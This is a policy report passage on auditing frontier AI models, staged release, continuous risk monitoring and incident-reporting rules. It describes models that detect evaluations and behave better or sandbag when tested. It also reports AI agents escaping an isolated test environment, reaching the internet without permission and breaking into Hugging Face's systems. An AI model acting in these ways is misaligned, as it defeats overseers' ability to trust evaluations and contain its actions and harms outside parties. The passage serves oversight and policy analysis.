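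Connecticut is instead trying a licensed market of private checkers, known as independent verification organisations. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a voluntary pilot from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031, with at most five organisations. It also repeals the version that legislators passed earlier that year in *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026). An AI company that passes verification can present this as evidence if a private party sues it for injury or property damage, but only for the risks that the verifier was approved to check. The company cannot use the evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the right to use it if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction that the verifier required.

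Under the act, each applicant to be a verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, measures and targets, and the Department of Consumer Protection decides whether to approve them. This gives verifiers a larger role than Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, suggests when it describes the state as setting safety goals that verifiers then check. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. That is long enough to learn whether companies sign up, but too short to learn whether verified models cause fewer rare disasters.

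Ohio's House Bill 628 would go further than Connecticut, where verification is one piece of evidence among others. The attorney general would license the verifiers, and companies could choose whether to use them. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, developers and deployers of verified models would get a rebuttable presumption against civil liability, meaning a court would assume they were not liable unless the victim proved otherwise. The bill had three committee hearings in March 2026, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page listed no later action as of 1 September. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the two-year session ends.

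Such a presumption also weakens liability's deterrent effect, because in Shavell's model it works like a lower chance that victims sue. If the presumption halved the chance that a victim could collect, it would halve the firm's incentive to pay for safety measures that the verifier does not check. The presumption would make Ohio safer only if verification improved safety by more than the weaker deterrent reduced it.

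The federal proposals have changed since June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June, would require audits every six months. The draft's *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office gives no interval, and the office's question-and-answer sheet (2026) refers to "ongoing assessments". The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. Its rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would require yearly compliance audits of large developers and, for the very largest, continuing assessment by a licensed verifier.

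That verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a much harder question than the one Illinois asks its auditors to answer. Suppose a model brings benefits of $100 billion a year and might cause a $5 trillion disaster. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 1%, the expected harm is $50 billion a year and the model passes, but at 3% the expected harm is $150 billion and it fails. No one can measure such a probability to within a factor of three, and a specialist in hacking or biology has no particular skill at valuing the benefits. The industry's complaint about missing standards is fair here. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers and minimum requirements for frameworks.

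The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own audit and verification duties on frontier developers, and Trahan's office names the Illinois law as a target. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, Illinois might never hold an audit. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the requirement for outside assessment but not the whole bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that its lead sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

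| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What the outsider judges |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Operating, voluntary | The model, for each systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; audit duty removed | Nothing |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Enacted; pilot from October 2027 | The model, against targets the verifier proposed |
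| Ohio HB 628 | In committee | The model or application, voluntarily |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since split up | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Compliance yearly; adequacy continuously for the largest developers |

None of the American schemes has produced a verdict yet, so nobody knows how strict their examiners will be.

### Can a tester be independent of the company that pays?

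Weil objects that under these schemes developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that disliked the rating it expected from one agency could go to another, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. An AI verifier known to be strict could lose customers in the same way.

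Illinois forbids an audit if the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, and forbids the developer to make the auditor's fee depend on the result. Connecticut can withdraw a verifier's approval if a model the verifier passed causes the kind of harm the verifier was meant to prevent, and the cause was a material flaw in its methods. Under the June federal draft, a verifier could lose its licence for failing to stay independent or for using obsolete methods. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

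The bans on shareholdings and success fees are useful, but they don't solve the main problem, which is that the auditor wants next year's contract. The threat of losing a licence can counter that incentive if the regulator is likely enough to notice a lenient verdict. Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years, for a total of $10 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it costs the auditor an expected $4 million. If the licence is worth $30 million in future profits, the threat of losing it outweighs that cost only when the chance of being caught for leniency is above 4/30, or about 13%.

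Catastrophes are too rare to expose a lenient verifier that often. On these figures, the regulator would have to retest at least one in seven verified models itself, even if its tests caught every lenient verdict. None of the laws or bills above requires this.

The market is also very small. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. If there are ten possible clients, losing one shrinks a verifier's market by a tenth. A verifier with a single large client will struggle to meet the Code's ban on financial dependence.

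In Connecticut, the loss of legal protection falls on the developer, which gives it a good reason to tell the verifier the truth but does not penalize a verifier who is too generous. The June federal draft would have protected verifiers from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. There is a case for that protection, since a small testing firm could never pay for a catastrophe and might refuse the work if it were liable. But Weil wants an examiner who loses money when the verdict is wrong, and the protection would remove that penalty. An insurer with enough capital to pay claims would fit that role better.

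The simplest remedy is to stop letting developers choose their own testers. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of administering the act, according to Levi and colleagues. A legislature could use a similar fee to pay auditors whom the state assigns. This would at least stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it would not make the auditors competent, and officials can have their own reasons for wanting a particular result.

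### When the model suspects a test

A model may recognise a test and behave better because of it, a problem that even honest and competent testers face and that auditors of banks and factories do not. Models increasingly write, in their reasoning before answering, that they may be in an evaluation. The EU's Code lists the ability to recognise an evaluation as a possible source of systemic risk, and requires testers to minimise the chance that a model deceives them, for example by deliberately performing badly (known as sandbagging).

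Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real tasks of a certain kind, and testers run 1,000 such tasks. If the model treats them all as real work, the testers will almost certainly see at least one failure. But if it treats 900 of them as likely tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 100 can reveal a failure. The chance that all 100 go well is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, in which case the testers would report 1,000 clean results.

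Some test results remain valid despite this problem. Misbehaviour is as serious a finding as before, even if the model suspected a test, and a model that shows a dangerous skill has that skill. Reassuring results, meaning good behaviour and low scores, lose their value, and these are the results a company relies on when it wants to release a model.

Testers can build scenarios from records of real work, so that the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. If they have the access that the Code describes, they can examine the model's internal activity as well as its words. They can also train the model further on the dangerous task, which makes it harder for it to hide a skill. None of these methods is complete. A model can suspect a test without saying so, and training it not to voice its suspicion may only make the suspicion harder to detect. A report should therefore give the share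 of runs in which the model showed signs of suspicion, present the results of the other runs separately, and treat even those results with some caution.

### Checking a report

A board member, regulator or insurer can judge much of a test report's worth without technical training. These questions cover the main points.

- Which version did the testers examine? For dangerous skills it should be one with few or no safeguards, and for safeguards it should be the one on sale. Find out what the developer changed afterwards.
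- What access did they ask for and not get? A tester who saw only the model's answers cannot say much about hidden reasoning.
- How long did they have, and how many people worked on it? Treat less than 20 business days as a reason to ask why.
- How hard did they push? Look for repeated runs, extra training, suitable tools and a comparison with the effort a real attacker would make. A low score without these proves little.
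- How many attempts lie behind each reassuring result? Divide three by that number to see how high the failure rate could still be.
- How often did the model seem to suspect a test, and did it behave differently when it did?
- Who chose the testers, who paid them, and do they hope for more work from the same company? Check for shareholdings and for fees that depend on the result.
- Could the developer edit the report or block its publication? If there are redactions, ask who has read the full text.
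- Which findings remain open? Each should have a named person responsible, a date, and a statement of what the company will not do until someone has fixed the problem.

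## Releasing in stages and deciding when to widen access

Once the outside testers have reported, the developer can open access in stages. If the aim is to find faults that tests miss but real users expose, the developer needs data on incidents before it widens access. Stages can also give others time to prepare, and for that purpose the developer needs data on their progress. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws is safer to release widely once the people who maintain the software have used it to find and fix them.

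Staged release is still a company practice rather than a legal duty. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists staged access as an example of a safeguard, and the US scheme for early government access is formally voluntary.

### Designing the stages

For each stage, a developer has to decide who gets access, which functions are on, how much exposure to allow, how long the stage must last, what evidence will justify moving on, and who can stop or reverse it. The developer whose model is skilled at both biology and hacking might choose something like this, with illustrative numbers.

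| Stage | Who gets access | What is on | Cap and minimum time | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 employees | Everything, on isolated computers | 4 weeks | Outside testers have finished; monitoring catches misbehaviour that engineers planted |
| Defenders | Vetted teams that maintain infrastructure or widely used software | Finding and fixing flaws in their own systems; no biology help | 50 teams, 12 weeks | The teams have fixed most of the serious flaws they found |
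| Businesses | Organisations with verified identities | General work, with filters on hacking and biology | 100,000 uses a day, 6 weeks | Hired attackers fail to beat the filters; incidents stay under a limit set beforehand |
| Public | A random 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone | The same, with tighter limits on new accounts | 2 weeks at each step | The limit holds among ordinary users; a rehearsed shutdown works |

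Limits on access should match the hazard. A cap on daily uses limits the damage from ordinary errors, but it does little to prevent biological misuse, where one determined user may be enough to cause serious harm. For that hazard, the developer has to leave the function off for everyone except a few laboratories it has checked.

The minimum time matters because people can use a popular product millions of times in a day, while attackers may need weeks to find a way past a filter. Some harms also take months to be noticed.

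Before each stage opens, the developer should write down what evidence would justify moving to the next one. Access should not widen until a named person signs a decision to widen it. If engineers change the model substantially during a stage, that stage should start again, because the earlier evidence came from a different product.

One person on duty should be able to stop a stage at any hour without asking the sales team. Restarting it should require the agreement of several people, at least one of whom gains nothing from the launch. Reversing a stage usually means returning to the previous one, which a developer that hosts its own model can do in minutes. Early customers' contracts should warn them that they may lose access, so that they do not rely on it for essential work. A regulator could also require more financial provision at each stage.

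A deployer needs its own stages. The grid operator could first let the model recommend actions that nobody carries out, and compare them with what its engineers did. Next, the engineers could act on the advice when they agree with it. Finally, the model could control equipment directly, but only as much as the operator's spare capacity could replace. An operator with 500 megawatts spare would let it control no more than 500 megawatts. The advice stage should last a full year, since summer and winter strain a grid differently.

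### How much a quiet stage proves

The 3/*n* rule for failed attacks on a filter also applies to a stage that passes without a serious incident.

Let *p* be the chance of a serious incident in any one use. If the uses are independent, the chance of *n* uses without an incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.*

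Showing that incidents occur less than once in a million uses takes about three million uses without an incident. If 1,000 people each made 20 requests a day, that would take 150 days. If one incident occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million uses in total to show the same thing.

Even that is weaker than it looks once access widens. If the developer goes from three million uses to 30 million a month, a rate of one in a million means 30 serious incidents a month, and the clean record does not exclude it. The developer therefore has to rely on stopping quickly as well. If it takes *d* days to notice an incident and stop, the upper bound on the rate is *r*, and the company will accept *A* further incidents in that time, the cap should be

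*uses per day = A / (r × d).*

With *A* = 1, *r* = one in a million and *d* = 10 days, the cap is 100,000 uses a day. If better monitoring cut *d* to one day, the cap would rise to 1 million uses a day.

The formula also assumes that somebody notices every incident. If people notice and trace only a fraction *q* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*nq*). A company that hears of one serious incident in ten needs 30 million uses with no reported incident, rather than three million, to rule out a rate of one in a million. Three other assumptions fail more badly.

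**Rare misuse.** Perhaps one user in ten million has both the wish and the skill to use the model for a mass attack. A service with 500 million users would have about 50 such people. A stage with 100,000 users would have a 99% chance of including none, so it would almost certainly pass without incident even if the filters were useless. Vetting early users makes the stage even less informative, because vetting is meant to keep such people out. For this hazard, *n* has to count serious attempts to cause harm, and in the early stages almost all of these come from hired attackers.

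**Correlated failures.** Uses are not independent when their failures can share a cause. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of uses by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of uses in each group and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a group. If 300 companies each account for 10,000 uses and ρ is 0.01, the three million uses provide about as much information as 30,000 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000.

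A fault that hits every customer at once, such as a bad update, is harder still to rule out, because *n* is then the length of time observed. Thirty days without such a failure show only that its daily chance is probably below 10%. To show with the same confidence that such failures happen less than once a century, the developer would have to watch for 300 years without seeing one. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments, so a single fault could reach very widely. Developers can deal with such faults only through design, for instance by sending each update to a few customers first and keeping a different model ready as a spare.

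Testing with careful early users can understate the risk of wider release. Suppose that security engineers catch 95 of every 100 dangerous errors the model makes, and ordinary users catch 50. Ordinary users then let through ten times as many. If engineers use the model three million times without an incident, that supports an upper bound of one incident per million uses for engineers, but one per 100,000 for the public. At a million public uses a day, that could mean ten incidents daily.

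The developer can correct for this by counting errors that users caught as well as those that did harm. If the engineers caught 20 dangerous errors in three million uses, a public that misses half of such errors would be harmed by about ten over the same number of uses. The table starts the public stage with a random 1% of users for the same reason, because volunteers and favourite customers are likely to be more skilled than the people who come after them.

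### What medicine and finance can teach

Drug companies have released products in stages for decades. A new medicine typically goes to 20 to 100 people in phase 1, which looks for dangerous side effects, up to several hundred in phase 2, and 300 to 3,000 in phase 3, which tests whether it works. A committee independent of the company can often stop a large trial early, and the company cannot sell the drug until a regulator approves it.

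Medicine has the same difficulty with rare events. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of missing it. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

The comparison with clinical trials suits some AI risks well. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends a graduated rollout "as in clinical trials" to study the effects of chatbots on mental health. The people at risk are the users, who can agree to take part, and researchers can compare them with a similar group who have no access.

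The analogy with drug trials fails for misuse. The victims of a cyberattack never agreed to join a trial, and even a small release does not limit what one attacker can do with an answer. Attackers also study a model's filters to find ways around them, which a disease cannot do with a drug. A drug's formula stays fixed after phase 3, whereas developers keep altering their models and connecting them to new tools.

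Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, offers a closer model for deployers. Since 2025, its AI Live Testing scheme has let firms try AI systems on real customers while the regulator observes. A bank might try an AI adviser on a few thousand customers and discuss the results with the FCA before offering it to millions.

This works because a bank's mistakes are usually limited in size, the bank can repay its customers, and the regulator already knows the business. A supervisor watching a test of a model that can help design a pathogen would have none of these advantages. The FCA's approach could suit the grid operator if the energy regulator has people who understand both grids and AI. The model's developer would learn little about misuse from it.

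### Staged releases so far

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt at staged release with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest version at first. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers had trained and released a model of about the same size.

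The episode shows the weakness of relying on lessons from each stage when a developer releases open weights. OpenAI could not withdraw a version after publishing it, only pause before releasing the next. The lack of visible misuse was also weak evidence of safety, because spammers do not disclose which tools they use. The fears look exaggerated now, but the stakes were low and the delay did little harm.

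Anthropic had a more serious reason to delay wider access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The model could by itself find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave it first to organisations that defend infrastructure and widely used software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in the whole of 2025.

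Bengio and colleagues describe a similar jump elsewhere, with the number of flaws found in some critical software up by more than 1,000%. These are the best available figures for the value of early access, but they count repairs, not prevented attacks, and a repair protects nobody until users install it.

Anthropic later made a public version, Fable 5, which Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* describes as Mythos with several additional safeguards. Releasing one model in two forms lets a developer widen access for most work while limiting the riskiest functions to a few users, but only as long as the safeguards work. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way round them, and the Commerce Department then forced Anthropic to withdraw both versions for nineteen days in June. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling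 precedent it sets*, Anthropic then agreed to confine Mythos 5 to approved American organisations.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed on 26 June. OpenAI had planned to open it to everyone that day, but at the government's request it began with what it called a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it had told the government who was taking part. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further, describing the partners as vetted by the government. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

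The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's announcement and the Axios report, but neither quoted passage gives the evidence that justified widening access after twelve days. Without a stated test for widening access, a limited release delays the launch, but other developers and the public learn nothing from it about when the next limited release should end.

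In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a pause with a stated condition. The company had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Both decisions made access depend on the state of the safeguards, as a staged release should.

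Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports a separate decision by Anthropic to put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. The company wants to protect its weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. It may extend the delay in January. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants any company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model in this way. Such a rule would in effect add a stage before the first in the table, since a model can do harm inside the company that made it.

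*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the Tech Trenches blog, points out that no outsider saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It adds that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Outsiders would have the same difficulty checking the pause on general release. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, whom Anthropic has given what it calls "employee-like access", could in principle confirm both the delay and the reasons for ending it. But the commentator Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

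Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responds to an earlier Amodei essay by asking whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that the company proposing the pace was also ahead of its competitors. Amodei proposes legislation, though no such federal law exists. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for a law: risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace of development.

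### Government access before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking skills.
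- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government can choose together which trusted partners get the model early.

The 30 days come before the partners' stage, so the public could wait much longer. Thirty days include about 21 working days, close to the 20 considered appropriate for most outside evaluations under the EU's code, but the window is "up to" 30 days and can be much shorter. The test covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at biology would fall outside the scheme. The order also does not specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming.

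An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, identifies other gaps: developers can decline to take part, the government may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems would also give spies an attractive target.

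The administration finished the framework by early August but has not published it. In October it told the group Protect Democracy, which had sued for the records, that it would withhold all 30 of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July among them. Conner's October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), notes that because the framework is secret, it is unclear which models it covers and whether developers may still share those models with foreign governments. A company planning its stages may therefore not know what the first gate is until it reaches it.

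### Is the framework a licence?

Section 3(c) of the order bars its use to create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for releasing AI models. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in the order, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that the scheme stops short of formal licensing.

The argument that the order is a licence in practice rests on what happened next. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank where Conner is a vice president, the government used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then launched it broadly after reportedly getting the go-ahead. The Center argued that no single step created a licence, but that together they left developers afraid to refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation reached much the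 same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, which called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The law does not require a developer to get permission for a release, but after June it could not safely assume that the government would leave a disputed release alone. The evidence for a settled practice is still thin, consisting of one forced withdrawal and one reported approval. Neither shows whether the government would act against a developer that declined to hand over a model.

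The framework's lack of public procedure matters more for stage design than its label. An ordinary licence comes with published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal, and the framework has none of these in public. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and court review. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would be closer to that than the present arrangement is.

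### Who gains from early access

A group that gets a powerful model months before everyone else can repair its software, but it can also build products sooner and could look for weaknesses in its competitors' systems. When a government helps choose the group, the advantage can also become political. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, an administration secretly gives one party's national committee early access before an election and refuses the other's. In the second, it delays a company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead.

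Early access is pointless unless it gives defenders a head start, but the developer can limit the advantage partners gain from it. It can restrict them to testing their own systems, log what they do, end their access on a fixed date and require them to pass on any flaw that affects others. The executive order's plan for a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs would help with this. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which a developer would probably overlook if it chose its biggest customers as partners.

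The selection rules need to be public even if some partners' names stay secret. An outside auditor could then compare the list with the rules. Auditors cannot check either the framework or the choice of GPT-5.6 partners this way, so the objection is stronger against current practice than against staged release in general.

### What happens when rivals do not wait

Delaying a release also gives competitors time to catch up. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Stratfor warned in June that American limits on release could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

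Delay can also reduce safety if it lets a less careful developer take the lead. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill. A three-month stage could therefore end just as anyone can download a model of similar ability with safeguards that are easy to remove.

This limits how long the defenders' stage is useful, but it is also a strong reason to have one. If defenders fix 60% of the remaining serious flaws each month, about 69% are still open after twelve days, 40% after one month and about 6% after three months. If a comparable open-weight model arrives after three months, a company that used the whole period has protected most of the software, a chance it would have lost by launching at once. A longer wait would gain little, because attackers would by then have the other model.

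According to Zvi's summary, Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back, such as limits on chip exports. This argument is more convincing for a six-week delay than for a six-month one. It also does not help a company whose closest rivals are American. A common rule would be better for that company than a voluntary pause. If every developer had to wait the same 60 days, none would lose its place to another, although competitors outside the law's reach would still gain.

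Delaying a release may cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced its delay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise shows at most that investors did not see the delay as a disaster.

### When the last stage is irreversible

Every safeguard in a staged release depends on the developer being able to return to an earlier stage, which is no longer possible once the weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

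Supporters of open models rightly point out that open weights let researchers study a model closely and let companies adapt it without depending on one supplier. A developer can keep these benefits and still release in stages if it makes publishing the weights a separate, final stage with a harder test. It could first offer the model through its own servers, and publish the weights only after outside testers had removed the safeguards, retrained the model to do harm and found the result no more dangerous than models already in circulation.

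The 3/*n* rule is of little use in deciding whether to publish a model's weights. A long record of harmless use on the developer's servers comes from a model with filters and monitoring, and the published version will have neither. Bengio and colleagues say that careful filtering of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Because that filtering happens before training, a developer has to decide before then whether it may publish the weights.

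Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them without testing the model first. Limiting access to 50 vetted teams achieves little if an intruder can copy the model from the developer's servers, so secure storage of the weights should be a condition for opening even the staff stage.

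## Assessing the risk continuously after release

A decision to widen access can go out of date, so someone has to keep measuring the risk and be ready to reopen the decision. The law covers this only in part, mainly through duties to report serious incidents.

### What to watch

Near misses are often more useful to track than incidents. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because someone caught it or by luck. Suppose a grid operator's engineers catch 200 dangerous errors by the model in a year, and four others get through and do damage. If an update made dangerous errors 50% more common, the engineers would expect to catch 300 and six to cause damage. Chance alone typically moves a count of 200 by about 14 and a count of four by about two, so the rise to 300 would be unmistakable, but the rise to six could easily be due to chance.

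Misuse is harder to detect, because a careful attacker splits a job into harmless-looking requests and spreads them over several accounts. The developer has to look for patterns across accounts, such as ten new customers who each ask about a different part of the same industrial controller.

The developer also needs to log every change to the weights, filters, standing instructions, tools and computing time allowed for each answer. The log should also include customers' new uses and growth in the number of requests, because four times as many requests will lead to roughly four times as many incidents even if the risk per request stays the same.

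The developer sees requests from all its customers but rarely learns what happened next, and the grid operator, which does see the consequences, may not know that the developer has changed the model. Their contract should therefore oblige the developer to announce changes in advance and the operator to report near misses within days.

### From signal to decision

Suppose the model orders a breaker to open at a substation it has no permission to control, and a safety device blocks the command. The power stays on, and the engineer on duty files a report. That report is a signal that the risk may need reassessing. Other signals come from automated monitors, customers, outside researchers and news of incidents at other companies.

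The next step is triage, in which staff decide how serious the signal could be and whether the problem is still happening. They should grade it by what would have happened if the safety device had failed, in this case a blackout, because grading it by actual harm would give it the lowest priority. They also need the power to act before they know the cause, here by limiting the model to giving advice.

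OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the Hugging Face breach described below. Its monitors alert staff at any hour to the most severe flags. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is sound because it requires evidence to continue the activity rather than to stop it.

Engineers then reassess the risk. They might replay the night's conditions 300 times on a test copy and find that the model oversteps in six runs, while the version from before last week's update never does. The update is then the likely cause, but they must also check for the same fault at every other customer using the new version and find out why the release tests missed it.

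A named person then uses the criteria set at release to decide whether to carry on, restrict the model, return to an earlier stage or withdraw it. Finally, someone records the evidence, the decision, the reasons and the conditions for restoring access where the people who handle the next signal will find them.

### Events that should reopen the decision

Some events should force a fresh safety decision without anyone having to argue for one.

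| Event | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model or changes its filters | A sample of the release tests, and all of them if the sample gives different results |
| The model gets new tools, wider permissions or less human checking | The whole system in its new set-up |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs, in this model or a similar one | The part of the assessment that missed it, for every customer |
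| A customer puts the model to a new critical use | Whether the use is covered, and the worst credible result |
| Use, or the number of dependents, doubles | The cap on use and the recovery plan |
| Someone publishes a way past the filters or steals the weights | The safeguards, and who can still reach the riskiest functions |

The EU's code of practice comes closest to this approach. Its safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, requires each signatory to give the Commission's AI Office a model report justifying the release, and to update it when there are reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification. The chapter's examples include new tools, changed uses, and serious incidents or near misses. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before the changed model reaches the market.

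For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip an update if it has not changed the model, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

Illinois relies mainly on a scheduled check, its yearly compliance audit. The state's act also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer's framework must describe what triggers an update to the framework and when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but the developer sets those criteria.

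AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires certified agents to pass technical tests every quarter. If a fault appears on a random day, yearly tests would find it after six months on average and quarterly tests after six weeks. The Illinois audit does not test the model, so it might miss the fault entirely.

An event trigger can prompt a review before a fault affects anyone, but under the EU's code the developer judges whether the event was important enough to require one. Scheduled reviews don't depend on that judgment, and they also catch slow changes that no single event marks, such as engineers checking the model's advice a little less carefully each month. A sensible rule would combine the table's triggers with a quarterly test, and reserve the yearly audit for checking that the developer acted on both.

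### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The EU and three US states set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. California's rule is in the statute text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Regime | First report due within | Clock starts when the developer | Status in December 2026 |
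|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | becomes aware that its model was involved | Voluntary, in operation |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovers the incident | In force since January 2026 |
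| New York | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk | determines that an incident occurred | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The EU's code also asks for updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

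The start of a reporting period can matter more than its length. New York's starts when the developer itself determines that there is something to report, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). A company that investigates for a month before reaching a conclusion may therefore still report on time. Illinois has a better rule, which starts the period when the developer reasonably believes there is something to report and lets it amend the report later.

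The Illinois and California definitions of a "critical safety incident" exclude most near misses. Both count a theft of weights or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. They also cover harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

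### Two breaches in 2026

In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report describe the sequence of events.

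- In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents.
- On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents had crashed an internal service. The leaders handling it did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed testing.
- From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face.
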